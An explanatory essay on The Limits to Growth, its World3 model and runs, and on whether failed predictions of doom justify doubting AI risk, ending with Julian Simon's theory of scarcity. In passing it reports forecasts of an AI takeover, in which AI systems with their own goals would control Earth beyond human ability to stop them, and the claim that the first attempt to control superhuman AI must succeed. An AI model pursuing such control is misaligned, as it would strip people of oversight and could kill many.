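# The Limits to Growth and the Argument That Predictions of Doom Always Fail, as Used Against AI Risk

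## What The Limits to Growth said and how its model worked

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a short book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, then researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used a computer model of the world to study how long population and industry could keep growing. They concluded that, unless the world changed course, growth would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would probably then fall steeply. The book became famous, and economists attacked it. People who doubt AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe or even human extinction, now cite the book as a case of experts who frightened the public with a model and turned out to be wrong.

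*The Limits to Growth* is usually listed with other predictions of doom. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population always tends to outgrow the food supply, so hunger and disease must hold it down. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that starvation would spread within a few decades and, as the blog post *50 years of limits to growth* summarises it, eventually reach the middle class of the industrialised countries. Y2K, or the millennium bug, was the fear that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, because "00" could also mean 1900.

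### The Club of Rome and the MIT team

The Club of Rome commissioned the work. The Club grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, where Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, economists, businessmen and officials from ten countries. By 1972 it had about seventy members, none of them in public office. It studied what Peccei called the "problematique", a set of troubles including poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and inflation that worsen one another, so that governments fail when they tackle them one at a time. The Club lacked a method for studying these troubles together, and Jay Forrester had one.

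Forrester was an electrical engineer who had built the largest digital computer of its day and invented the form of memory that became standard in later computers. In 1956 he moved to MIT's management school and began applying the engineering idea of feedback to companies, and later to cities. For example, he attributed waves of hiring and layoffs to managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He called this approach system dynamics. According to the science writer Brian Hayes in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), Forrester went to a Club of Rome meeting in 1970, sketched a model of the world economy and environment on the flight home, and had a working prototype, World2, within weeks.

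The Club offered to sponsor more of this work. Forrester preferred to finish his own book on World2, so Dennis Meadows, his colleague and former student, took on the project with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Meadows put together a team of seventeen, who enlarged the model into World3.

In an interview, the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025), Randers recalls that when members first heard the results, in Canada in 1971, they thought the team had missed the problems that mattered. The Club's commentary at the back of the book mentions meetings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro that summer and reports no substantial disagreement. Donella Meadows then wrote a new version for ordinary readers on her own, while the others went on building models, and that version became the book. The Club gives 2 March 1972 as the publication date in *The Limits to Growth+50*, and the team presented the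 book at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington the same month.

Randers says that Washington hated the book and that this hostility made people curious. Dutch readers bought hundreds of thousands of copies in a few weeks. Nobody seems to know how many copies were sold worldwide. Hayes gives 10 million, and The Nation's *‘The Limits to Growth’* gives 12 million in 37 languages. Randers says that he and Dennis Meadows believe the total is three to four million, and notes that Wikipedia claims 30 million.

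### Stocks, flows and feedback

World3's five main sectors are population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, which are accumulated quantities, and flows, which add to or reduce them. Hayes compares the model's diagram to the plan of an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. Population is a stock that rises with births and falls with deaths. Industrial capital, which means factories and machines, rises with investment and falls as equipment wears out. Farmland grows when farmers clear new fields and shrinks through erosion and the spread of towns. Pollution accumulates as industry and farming release it and declines as the environment breaks it down. Nonrenewable resources are a single stock that combines oil, iron and every other fuel and ore, and it can only shrink because it has no inflow.

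Every stock obeys a bookkeeping rule that system dynamics calls a level equation. In DYNAMO, the programming language of Forrester's group, it looks like this:

V.K = V.J + DT × (IN.JK − OUT.JK)

V is the stock, J and K are two successive moments, DT is the time between them, and IN.JK and OUT.JK are the rates of flow in and out during that interval. The new level is the old level plus what came in, minus what left. For example, if an economy has 100 units of capital, adds 8 a year through investment and loses 5 a year to wear, and DT is half a year, the next level is 100 + 0.5 × (8 − 5), or 101.5. The computer does this for all the stocks, calculates new flows from the new stocks, and repeats the cycle from 1900 to 2100.

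The second half of that cycle, where stocks set the flows, is what makes the system interesting. Factories produce the goods that become more factories. Write K for capital, and say that producing one unit of output a year takes v units of capital, that society reinvests a share s of its output, and that capital lasts L years on average. Each year capital then changes by roughly

K × (s/v − 1/L)

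This is a fixed percentage of K, so capital grows exponentially. With the round numbers v = 3, s = 0.3 and L = 20, the growth rate is 10 percent minus 5 percent, and capital doubles about every 14 years. This formula is much simpler than those in World3. Capital growth is a positive feedback loop, because more capital leads to still more. Population has one too, through births. Deaths and depreciation form negative loops, which counteract growth.

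As resources run down, mining companies turn to poorer ores, and a growing share f of all capital has to go into extracting materials, which leaves less for making anything else. The growth rate becomes s(1 − f)/v − 1/L. In the example, growth stops when f reaches one half. After that, investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks every year. This is, in simplified form, how industry collapses in World3.

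A population can approach a limit without crashing if it slows down in time and settles just below what its surroundings can support. Overshoot requires a delay. *Discovering Limits to Growth*, a post on the astrophysicist's blog Do the Math, demonstrates this with the standard equation for growth toward a limit, in which the rate of growth is A × (1 − A). Here A is the population as a fraction of the limit, and the term (1 − A) slows growth as A approaches 1, so the curve levels off smoothly. The post then makes this term depend on the population at an earlier time, which changes the rate at time t to A(t) × (1 − A(t − τ)), where τ is the delay. As τ increases, the curve overshoots 1 by a wider margin and oscillates around it before settling.

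World3 has many such delays. In the model, parents want fewer children as incomes rise, but this change in attitude may take a generation or two. A young population then keeps growing for decades even after the birth rate falls. The team estimated that if Mexico's birth rate fell to replacement level by 2000, its population would still grow until 2060, from 50 million to 130 million. Overshoot can also destroy part of what a population lives on, which the simple equation leaves out. Deer without predators, for example, can strip their range so thoroughly that the soil washes away, and the land then supports fewer deer than before. When this happens, the population does not recover to its earlier level. The team called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

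The program is small by present standards. Hayes, who translated it line by line into JavaScript, counts about 150 equations, of which 12 are level equations and 21 set the rates of flow. The rest are "auxiliary" equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another, and he found most of the difficulty in them. A stock of people or machines can change only by what flows in or out, but no such law constrains an equation for how much longer people live when a country spends more on clinics. The model also needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, each of which someone had to choose from the available data.

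In World3, for example, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The program multiplies the four effects and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding them instead would have given a very different result for a total failure of health services. Meadows and colleagues had almost no worldwide data on how pollution affects life expectancy. They assumed that ten times as much pollution as in 1970 would hardly shorten lives and that a hundred times as much would shorten them greatly, and they called this a best guess. They kept it because the model behaved much the same when they tried other plausible curves.

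*The Limits to Growth* generally defended its numbers by arguing that wrong values might make a collapse come earlier or later, but that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether one happens at all. This argument did not persuade economists.

### The runs

The standard run assumes that the world after 1970 keeps working as it had since 1900, with no major change in values or policies. Up to 1970, the curves roughly follow history. Population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, and about 95 percent of the resources of 1900 remain in 1970. The team gave the model enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which they considered generous compared with their own table of mineral reserves.

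Then exponential growth uses up the stock. Extraction takes more and more capital, investment falls behind depreciation, and industry declines. Farming and health care decline with it, because they have come to depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, then falls as more people die from lack of food and medical services.

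The team deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the time axis vague, so any date for the collapse is a reader's interpretation of the curves. Hayes describes resources running out by the middle of the twenty-first century, causing steep declines in industry, food and population. Do the Math puts the crash as early as 2020. Meadows and colleagues said that the exact timing was meaningless but that growth would stop well before 2100. Later researchers have compared the curves with what happened after 1970.

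The team's next run doubles the resources, since there may be far more oil and ore than they first assumed. Industry grows larger and lasts longer, but it also pollutes more, until the environment can no longer absorb the waste. Pollution then shoots up, food production drops and the death rate jumps. Hayes places this crisis a few decades after the one in the standard run.

Most of the extra resources are also gone by the end of the run. Doubling them adds little time because use keeps growing. If use grows at a rate g, a stock that would last S years at today's rate of use lasts only ln(1 + gS)/g years. At 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76.

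The team kept adding better technology to the model. They added nuclear power and recycling, which cut the need for new raw materials to a quarter, but pollution still ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the world ran short of farmland. When they doubled crop yields, industry grew so large that pollution rose again despite the controls. When they also added perfect voluntary birth control, population levelled off for a time at an average income close to that of the United States in 1970. Growth still ended before 2100, this time because of simultaneous problems with soil, resources and pollution.

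Stopping growth itself did work in the model. In the first stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 the world builds only enough new capital to replace what wears out. Six other changes begin in 1975. Industry cuts both resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their earlier levels, people spend more on services and less on manufactured goods, capital goes to food production even where it is unprofitable, farmers restore their soil, and factories and machines last longer. Population ends up slightly above its level in the early 1970s. Each person has more than twice as much food as in 1970, and life expectancy is nearly 70. Average income is about $1,800 a year, roughly the European average at the time and half the American one.

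The team admitted that nobody could impose zero growth overnight. A gentler run, in which couples wanted two children on average and had perfect birth control, also stabilised, with more people and fewer goods per person. But when the team delayed the same policies from 1975 to 2000, the modelled world ran short of food and resources before 2100. It used up about as many resources in those 25 years as the earlier run had in 125. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a study of the book's scenarios and later updates, finds that avoiding collapse always requires the whole world to stabilise population, capital and pollution in a coordinated way.

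### What the team concluded

The Limits to Growth states three conclusions near the front of the book. The first is that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years", and the most probable result would be a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. The second is that people could still change these trends and create a stable world that met everyone's basic needs. The third is that the sooner people began working toward such a world, the better their chances of achieving it.

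So the famous prediction is conditional, and its deadline is about 2072. The team also warned readers against treating the graphs as exact forecasts. They compared their knowledge to knowing that a ball thrown straight up will slow, stop and come down, without knowing how high it will go. Yet The Limits to Growth also states that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Hayes thinks such blunt sentences undercut the disclaimers, and it is hard to disagree. A reader in 1972 could reasonably have concluded that scientists had predicted a collapse.

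### The AI warnings of 2026

The warnings that people now compare with the book have much shorter deadlines. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how events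 might unfold, members of the group had already named 2027 as the single most likely year for AI of roughly human ability, though it was not their median estimate. The biggest single piece of evidence for the new forecasts was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is speeding up the work. This is another positive feedback loop, and the group has a formal model of it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. The group wants the industry to pause, or at least to slow down substantially.

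In the same week, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three evening lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth and that nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year alone at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His host was Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton told the audience that superintelligence is closer than people had expected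 and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Many people remain unconvinced, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, included a section on the sceptics when he collected the reactions a week later.

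## The case that failed predictions of doom should make us doubt AI risk

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and hundreds of other people in technology signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in Time magazine that a pause was not enough. He wrote that if anyone built an AI smarter than humans, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Two days later McKenzie (2023) compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich in *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?*, published in the newsletter Pessimists Archive. The article opens with the line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", then attributes it to Ehrlich, who said it more than fifty years earlier. McKenzie is making the track-record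 argument, which holds that because past predictions of doom failed, the present one probably will too.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In the same week Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Sceptical essays followed within days. In one of them, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compared the new warnings with a century of predictions that the next great war would end civilisation.

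Only two of the five sceptics name The Limits to Growth. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, names both the book and Ehrlich in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). So does Recht (2026) in *The Doom Franchise*, a post written for a graduate seminar on forecasting. McKenzie names only Ehrlich. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions "the population bomb" and the old claim that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, but names neither Ehrlich nor the book. Mueller mentions none of this, since his subject is war. None of the five mentions Malthus. Even a completely successful defence of The Limits to Growth would therefore leave Mueller's list and most of McKenzie's essay unanswered.

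These writers also tend to treat four arguments as one, though each needs different evidence and supports a different conclusion. The arguments are about how often alarms have been wrong, why people raise them, what people can prove with a computer model, and the downsides of acting on alarms.

### Induction from the record

In its plainest form the argument goes:

1. Experts have predicted again and again that civilisation would soon collapse or that humanity would die out.
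2. Every such prediction whose date has passed has failed.
3. The warnings about AI belong to the same group.
4. So the warnings about AI are probably wrong.

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) gives good examples for the first two premises. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1970 Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that three quarters of all animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, and thought this might lead to human extinction.

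Mueller's list starts earlier, with Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, who warned in the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the historian Arnold Toynbee expected worse wars to follow. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known scholars of international relations, said that the world was moving toward a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. By Mueller's account, the alarmists turned next to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and AI was the only threat they had left when those subsided.

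The Limits to Growth joins the list because its shortages did not arrive. Landau-Taylor points out that food, metals, minerals and fossil fuels are all far more abundant than they were in 1972, and that rich countries have cleaned up most of the pollution that people feared then. Recht makes the same judgement in a few words in an earlier post for the seminar: the doom "did not play out". (The book's own deadline is about 2072, so whether it belongs among predictions that have already failed is open to dispute.)

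The induction works only if these predictions were false alarms, meaning warnings of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. If people prevented the harm because they were warned, the case is an averted harm, and it counts in favour of listening to warnings. Sceptics have an answer in Human Progress' *The End of the World Redux*, which attacks the 1972 book at length without discussing AI. It notes that humanity never took the book's advice. Population and output kept growing, governments never seriously tried to stop them, and the famines still did not come. Farmers grew more food because the agronomist Norman Borlaug and others bred better crops, and mining companies found more ore because scarcity raised its price.

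That answer is strong on food and minerals. It is weaker on pollution because, as the same essay shows, people acted on warnings, even if they chose cleaner technology over an end to growth. Governments took lead out of petrol, factories fitted filters to their chimneys, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Mueller's argument has a similar problem. He approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why no nuclear war happened, then some of the people on his list were describing a real danger.

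Other entries are poor examples. Lewis includes a pundit who warned in 2019 that a pandemic would rapidly kill tens of millions of people. He counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but most people would be glad to have had that warning.

People who take AI risk seriously first attack the third premise, that AI belongs in the group, and the blogger Scott Alexander has written a rebuttal to it. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and the share of true alarms within it is the base rate. The sceptics mostly assume their reference class without defending it. Landau-Taylor is an exception, since he says that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should evaluate it apart from the trend.

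Suppose we grant him and the others every premise anyway. How low should the risk then be? Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, says that if n alarms in a row have been false, and we know nothing else about how often alarms come true, the chance that the next one is true is

1/(n + 2)

After ten false alarms this gives 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. After fifty it gives about 2 percent, and it takes 98 to bring the figure down to 1 percent. The rule is crude because it assumes that all alarms have the same chance of being true and that, at the start, every value of that chance is equally likely. But it shows that ten or so failures alone still leave a substantial chance that the next alarm is true. Eight percent is not far below the number Hubinger posted, which set off the September essays. To conclude that AI is safe, a sceptic needs either a much longer list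 of comparable cases or a separate reason to think the danger is small.

Mueller also complains that today's alarmists have learned to hedge. Morgenthau said that nothing could be done, and every peaceful year made him look worse. If everyone is still alive in 2036, Mueller writes, people who now speak of a 10 percent risk can claim to have been 90 percent right. He is correct that survival would hardly test their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at zero gives survival a probability of 1, and someone who puts it at 10 percent gives it 0.9, so survival would favour the first person by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Russell gave survival one chance in four, so survival to 2000 counted against him by a factor of four.

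McKenzie instead asks by what date Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if doom has not come, and predicts that he never will. The question comes from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich. Some people who worry about AI risk accept that the demand is fair. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggested that readers of LessWrong, a forum where many such people gather, seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine suspected that people would by then be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that human-level AI was still very close. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 does give a date, though for AI capabilities rather than for doom, and any mistake in it would soon be apparent.

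People who make this argument draw very different conclusions from much the same list of failed predictions. McKenzie writes that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are both "utterly wrong", and Lewis calls the idea of an existential threat from AI nonsense with no basis in fact. Bailey asks only that readers take the fears with a grain of salt. Landau-Taylor wants readers to hold out for a complete argument before they believe in any apocalypse, but he accepts that technology may destroy civilisation some day. The record comfortably supports Bailey's conclusion and also supports Landau-Taylor's, but it does not support Lewis's.

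### A common cause behind the alarms

Some sceptics care less about how often alarms fail than about where they come from. Their argument is:

1. Something in human psychology or in modern society produces predictions of doom whether or not there is any danger.
2. That same thing produced the alarm about AI.
3. So the fact that many people are alarmed about AI is no evidence of danger.

This argument has an advantage over the induction from past failed predictions, because it does not require AI to resemble grain supplies or oil wells. It relies on a similarity between the people who worry about AI and the people who worried about food and oil.

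Landau-Taylor makes the most careful case, and it is a historical one. He looked for when the public first came to fear that technology would destroy civilisation, and found that it was after the First World War, not during the Industrial Revolution. In the second half of the nineteenth century intellectuals discussed the "coal question", the possibility that coal would run out and industrial society would end with it. The worry was reasonable, since coal was then the only industrial source of power, but the public hardly noticed. Since the First World War, the feared cause has changed from weapons in general to nuclear blasts, then to fallout and nuclear winter, and in parallel from overpopulation to pollution to global warming. He writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." When one mechanism loses its credibility or its audience, another takes its place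 and the conclusion stays the same.

He also describes how a prediction of apocalypse spreads. Intellectuals work out what would happen if some trend went to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then describe it vividly as happening within a decade or two, which requires looser arguments. He counts *The Limits to Growth* and *AI 2027* among the careful accounts, which include caveats, but activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, without anyone announcing that the apocalypse is no longer coming.

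Predictions can quickly lose detail when other people repeat them. A week after Hubinger posted his figure, Shendruk (2026) attacked it in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and gave its deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said "within the next decade".

Other sceptics propose other causes. McKenzie argues that humans evolved to see impending doom even where there is none. Lewis blames the atomic bomb and the decades of films about runaway science that followed it. He also blames a loss of faith in institutions after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and an internet where frightening stories draw the largest audiences. Several writers point to religion. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* says AI scenarios follow the standard sequence of a millenarian story, in which disgust with the present leads to a prophecy, then a time of trials, then a final struggle for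 survival. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student paper, argues that this religious context explains why predictions about AI have so consistently failed.

Others suspect a financial motive. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, observes that someone from the industry offers a scare story whenever AI drops out of the news, and thinks these stories help to attract investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls the whole idea a story that the industry has imposed. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, disagrees and thinks the researchers are sincere, but suggests that they enjoy the idea because there is some glory in imagining oneself in a war against machines.

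These explanations do not fit together well. If evolution causes the fear, people should have panicked about coal in the 1860s as readily as about oil in the 1970s, but Landau-Taylor gives evidence that they did not. Lewis dates the fear from 1945, but Baldwin was announcing the end of European civilisation more than a decade earlier. Marketing does not easily explain the warnings of Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut the AI industry down. Several causes may work at once, but a sceptic who can explain any alarm by choosing from a long list of causes has not shown that a particular one produced the alarm about AI.

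What the argument needs is a comparison between two probabilities, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds of danger after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm if there is danger) / P(alarm if there is none)

If experts would be just as alarmed without any danger, the fraction equals 1 and their alarm is no evidence of danger. If they would be twice as likely to be alarmed when the danger is real, the odds of danger double, so someone who started at 5 percent should move to about 9.5 percent. A taste for apocalypse makes the bottom of the fraction larger, but it does not make the top and bottom equal, and none of these writers tries to show that they are. Landau-Taylor's own history suggests that they differ, since people became afraid of modern weapons just after those weapons had killed millions.

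Even if the fraction is exactly 1, the argument only returns us to what we would have believed about AI had nobody raised the alarm, so it cannot show that AI is safe. Lewis says the question is not whether the people who warn about AI are right, "since they are not", and then looks for the reasons why they say such things. His explanation assumes they are wrong, so it cannot support that conclusion. Landau-Taylor avoids this mistake by treating the common pattern separately from how plausible any given scenario is. In an earlier essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium), he rated the premises of the case for AI doom from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven".

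### Authority borrowed from computers

The Limits to Growth matters more to Recht's argument than to any other sceptic's. He says that people have always predicted the end of the world, and that the present group is distinctive in using scientific computation. Computers, in his view, offer "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". He traces the practice to the 1970s, when World3 gave the look of scientific rigour to ideas that Ehrlich had supported with back-of-the-envelope calculations.

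The 1972 book is a closer match for AI forecasts than Malthus is, though Recht does not draw that comparison. Any reader could think through Malthus's argument about births and food unaided. The Limits to Growth presented curves from a computer model, World3, and most readers had to take its equations and chosen numbers on trust. The AI Futures Project also has a formal model. The book and the AI forecasts also tell a similar story, in which something grows exponentially and everyone dies if the growth continues.

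Written out, the argument is:

1. People trust a prediction more when it comes with numbers, graphs or a simulation.
2. In forecasts of doom, the numbers follow from assumptions that nobody has been able to test.
3. So the numbers deserve no more trust than the assumptions do, and the people who present them deserve less deference than they get.

*Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) shows how this can happen to an able and honest modeller. Jay Forrester's simulation of cities indicated that job programmes, training, federal aid and cheap housing were all making poor city centres worse. Cheap housing attracted more people than there were jobs for, and the crowding then kept richer residents away. Recht remarks that a dispassionate observer might say the simulation matched Forrester's politics. Forrester took it as a demonstration of what models could do, and went on to model the world.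 Feedback models are especially vulnerable to this problem, because one bad modelling choice can have large and unexpected effects, as other small changes can.

Recht also borrows the historian Kevin Baker's idea that people find simulations persuasive because they can play with them. A user who changes the inputs and watches different outcomes begins to trust the machine. People later bought the game SimCity because it had the same appeal.

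Recht gives a fair account of Forrester's reply, which is that everyone who makes policy uses some model, usually one in their head. Forrester argued that a computer model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can change them and see what happens. The history of World3 partly supports him, since outsiders have been able to examine the program line by line.

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerns numbers that aren't based on any model. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the probability of doom as a figure people make up because there are too many real considerations to keep in their heads. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says such figures mislead because journalists hear "10 percent" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed AI causing an extinction,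 and no field has a track record of predicting one. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject, since most of their predictions have been wrong.

Landau-Taylor applies the point to more elaborate work. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when AI might transform the world, in which she admitted assuming a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was simpler to analyse. Katja Grace has surveyed AI experts about when they expect superhuman AI, but Landau-Taylor sees no reason to think that collecting many guesses is informative about such an event. In a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also found speculative calculations of catastrophe and bold claims that often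 lacked support.

To succeed, the argument has to show in each case that changing the untested assumptions would change the conclusion. A general suspicion of models is not enough, because it would discredit too many of them. Recht himself observes that climate activists rely on more elaborate simulations than World3 and more extreme scenarios than those in The Limits to Growth, yet he is more sympathetic to the activists. The student paper on apocalyptic claims tries to distinguish climate scientists, whom it considers trustworthy, from AI researchers, whom it places closer to evangelical preachers. Both groups present graphs, so any such distinction has to be based on the evidence behind their models.

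The argument also applies to low estimates, because if nobody can justify 10 percent, nobody can justify a tenth of a percent either. It mostly doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who refuses to give dates and, as Landau-Taylor notes, rejects the practice of estimating when superhuman AI will arrive.

Recht concludes that experts should have less power to close the debate, not that AI is safe. He draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls quantified risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they turn a question for the public into a technical one that only experts may discuss. He also says that scenarios such as AI 2027 are "design documents, not forecasts", because they come out of conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. They describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build, and he thinks those desires are what should frighten us. This is a good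 criticism of anyone who treats the scenarios as neutral science, but it fails as a reason to worry less, because a plan with that much money behind it is more likely to come about than an extrapolation on a chart.

### The harm done by acting on alarms

A false alarm would do little damage if everyone ignored it. The last argument concerns what happens when governments listen:

1. Measures against a predicted catastrophe have real costs, and these can be very large.
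2. Nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe is likely enough, or that the proposed measures would do enough to prevent it, to justify those costs.
3. So governments should not adopt such measures until the evidence is better.

McKenzie argues that a pause would not save humanity, but would kill people whom drugs discovered with the help of AI could have saved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says much the same in his manifesto for faster technology. McKenzie also holds Ehrlich's ideas responsible for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) notes that Ehrlich himself favoured coercion.

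The harm from heeding The Limits to Growth is harder to measure, because nobody did. Sicco Mansholt came closest. He read a draft and was persuaded almost immediately, and in 1972, a month before he became president of the European Commission, he proposed heavy taxes on inessential goods and a strong reduction in material goods per person. His plans were not adopted. Human Progress argues that if the world had followed such advice, it would now lack cheap solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and much of its modern farming, and would be less able to deal with climate change. We can't test this claim, but it is a serious point, because stopping growth also stops the discoveries that solve later problems.

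Recht (2026), in *Into the Waves*, describes a case where governments did act on a model. On 16 March 2020 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in Britain if the government did nothing, 250,000 under milder measures and 20,000 if it shut society down. Their simulation had more than 900 parameters, almost all of them unknown, and they gave no margins of error. They nonetheless called suppression the only viable strategy, and many governments soon closed schools and businesses. Recht regards the report as advocacy for an untested policy that didn't produce the promised results. But Covid-19 was a real danger, so the case is better evidence about how governments choose a remedy than about whether to believe a warning.

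Lewis expects bad AI rules to hold back economies and hurt poorer people most. His main example of an exaggerated fear is mass unemployment. People have predicted it since the Luddites, and he says they have been wrong every time. That is a different fear from extinction, and a society can get through a bad decade for jobs. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk about the end of the world has made the situation worse.

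Bailey also argues for going ahead. According to the open letter of 2023, developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. He thinks this requires almost perfect foresight, which the record of failed predictions shows that humans lack. Societies learn about new technologies by trial and error, and he agrees with the economist Robin Hanson that it is better to write rules once we know how AI actually fails. Bailey was reassured that GPT-4 could reason only when somebody prompted it. That description was fair in 2023 and is now badly out of date, but the case for trial and error does not depend on it.

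This argument does depend on our surviving the errors. Yudkowsky claims that the first attempt at controlling a superhuman AI has to succeed, because nobody would be left to make a second. If he is right, the list of failed predictions is a reason for more caution, because it shows how poor our foresight is. So the argument needs some reason to think that AI will cause smaller failures we can learn from before it causes one we cannot undo.

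This argument also requires the least agreement about the risk. In an earlier essay, Landau-Taylor accepts the premises about AI for the sake of argument but still opposes slowing research, arguing that nobody has explained how doing so would lead to wiser decisions about AI. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10 percent estimate and oppose a pause for the same reason, if they thought the risk would still be 10 percent when the pause ended.

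## From Julian Simon to AI accelerationism

In 1981 the economist Julian Simon argued that predictions of doom had failed because human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time. People who share this view, called cornucopians, have repeated his argument ever since. In the 2020s it reached technology investors who favour accelerationism, the view that AI and other technology should be developed as fast as possible. Simon's argument is better than a bare list of failed predictions because it gives a mechanism for the failures, but it therefore holds only where that mechanism works.

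### Simon's theory of scarcity

When Simon began studying population in the 1960s, he thought its growth was one of the two main threats to humanity, along with war, and he hoped to help slow it. He changed his mind because he could not find data showing that population growth made countries poorer. Critics told him that more people would still use up the world's resources and ruin the environment, and he wrote a book to answer them.

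*The Ultimate Resource* (Simon, 1981), greatly expanded in the 1990s, describes how a shortage normally develops. As population and incomes grow, people want more of a resource such as copper, and its price rises. The high price makes it worthwhile to look for new deposits, recycle scrap, put less copper into each product or invent a substitute. Many who try this fail and lose their own money, but a few succeed, and the price ends up lower than it was before the shortage.

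In the last and most surprising step, Simon claims that people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. The shortage is temporary, he argues, but the knowledge gained from solving it lasts and spreads to people who never paid for it. Telephone companies that learned to send calls through glass fibre did not go back to copper when copper became cheap again. Simon thought the net gain was small, writing that one step backward leads to "1.0001 steps forward, or thereabouts".

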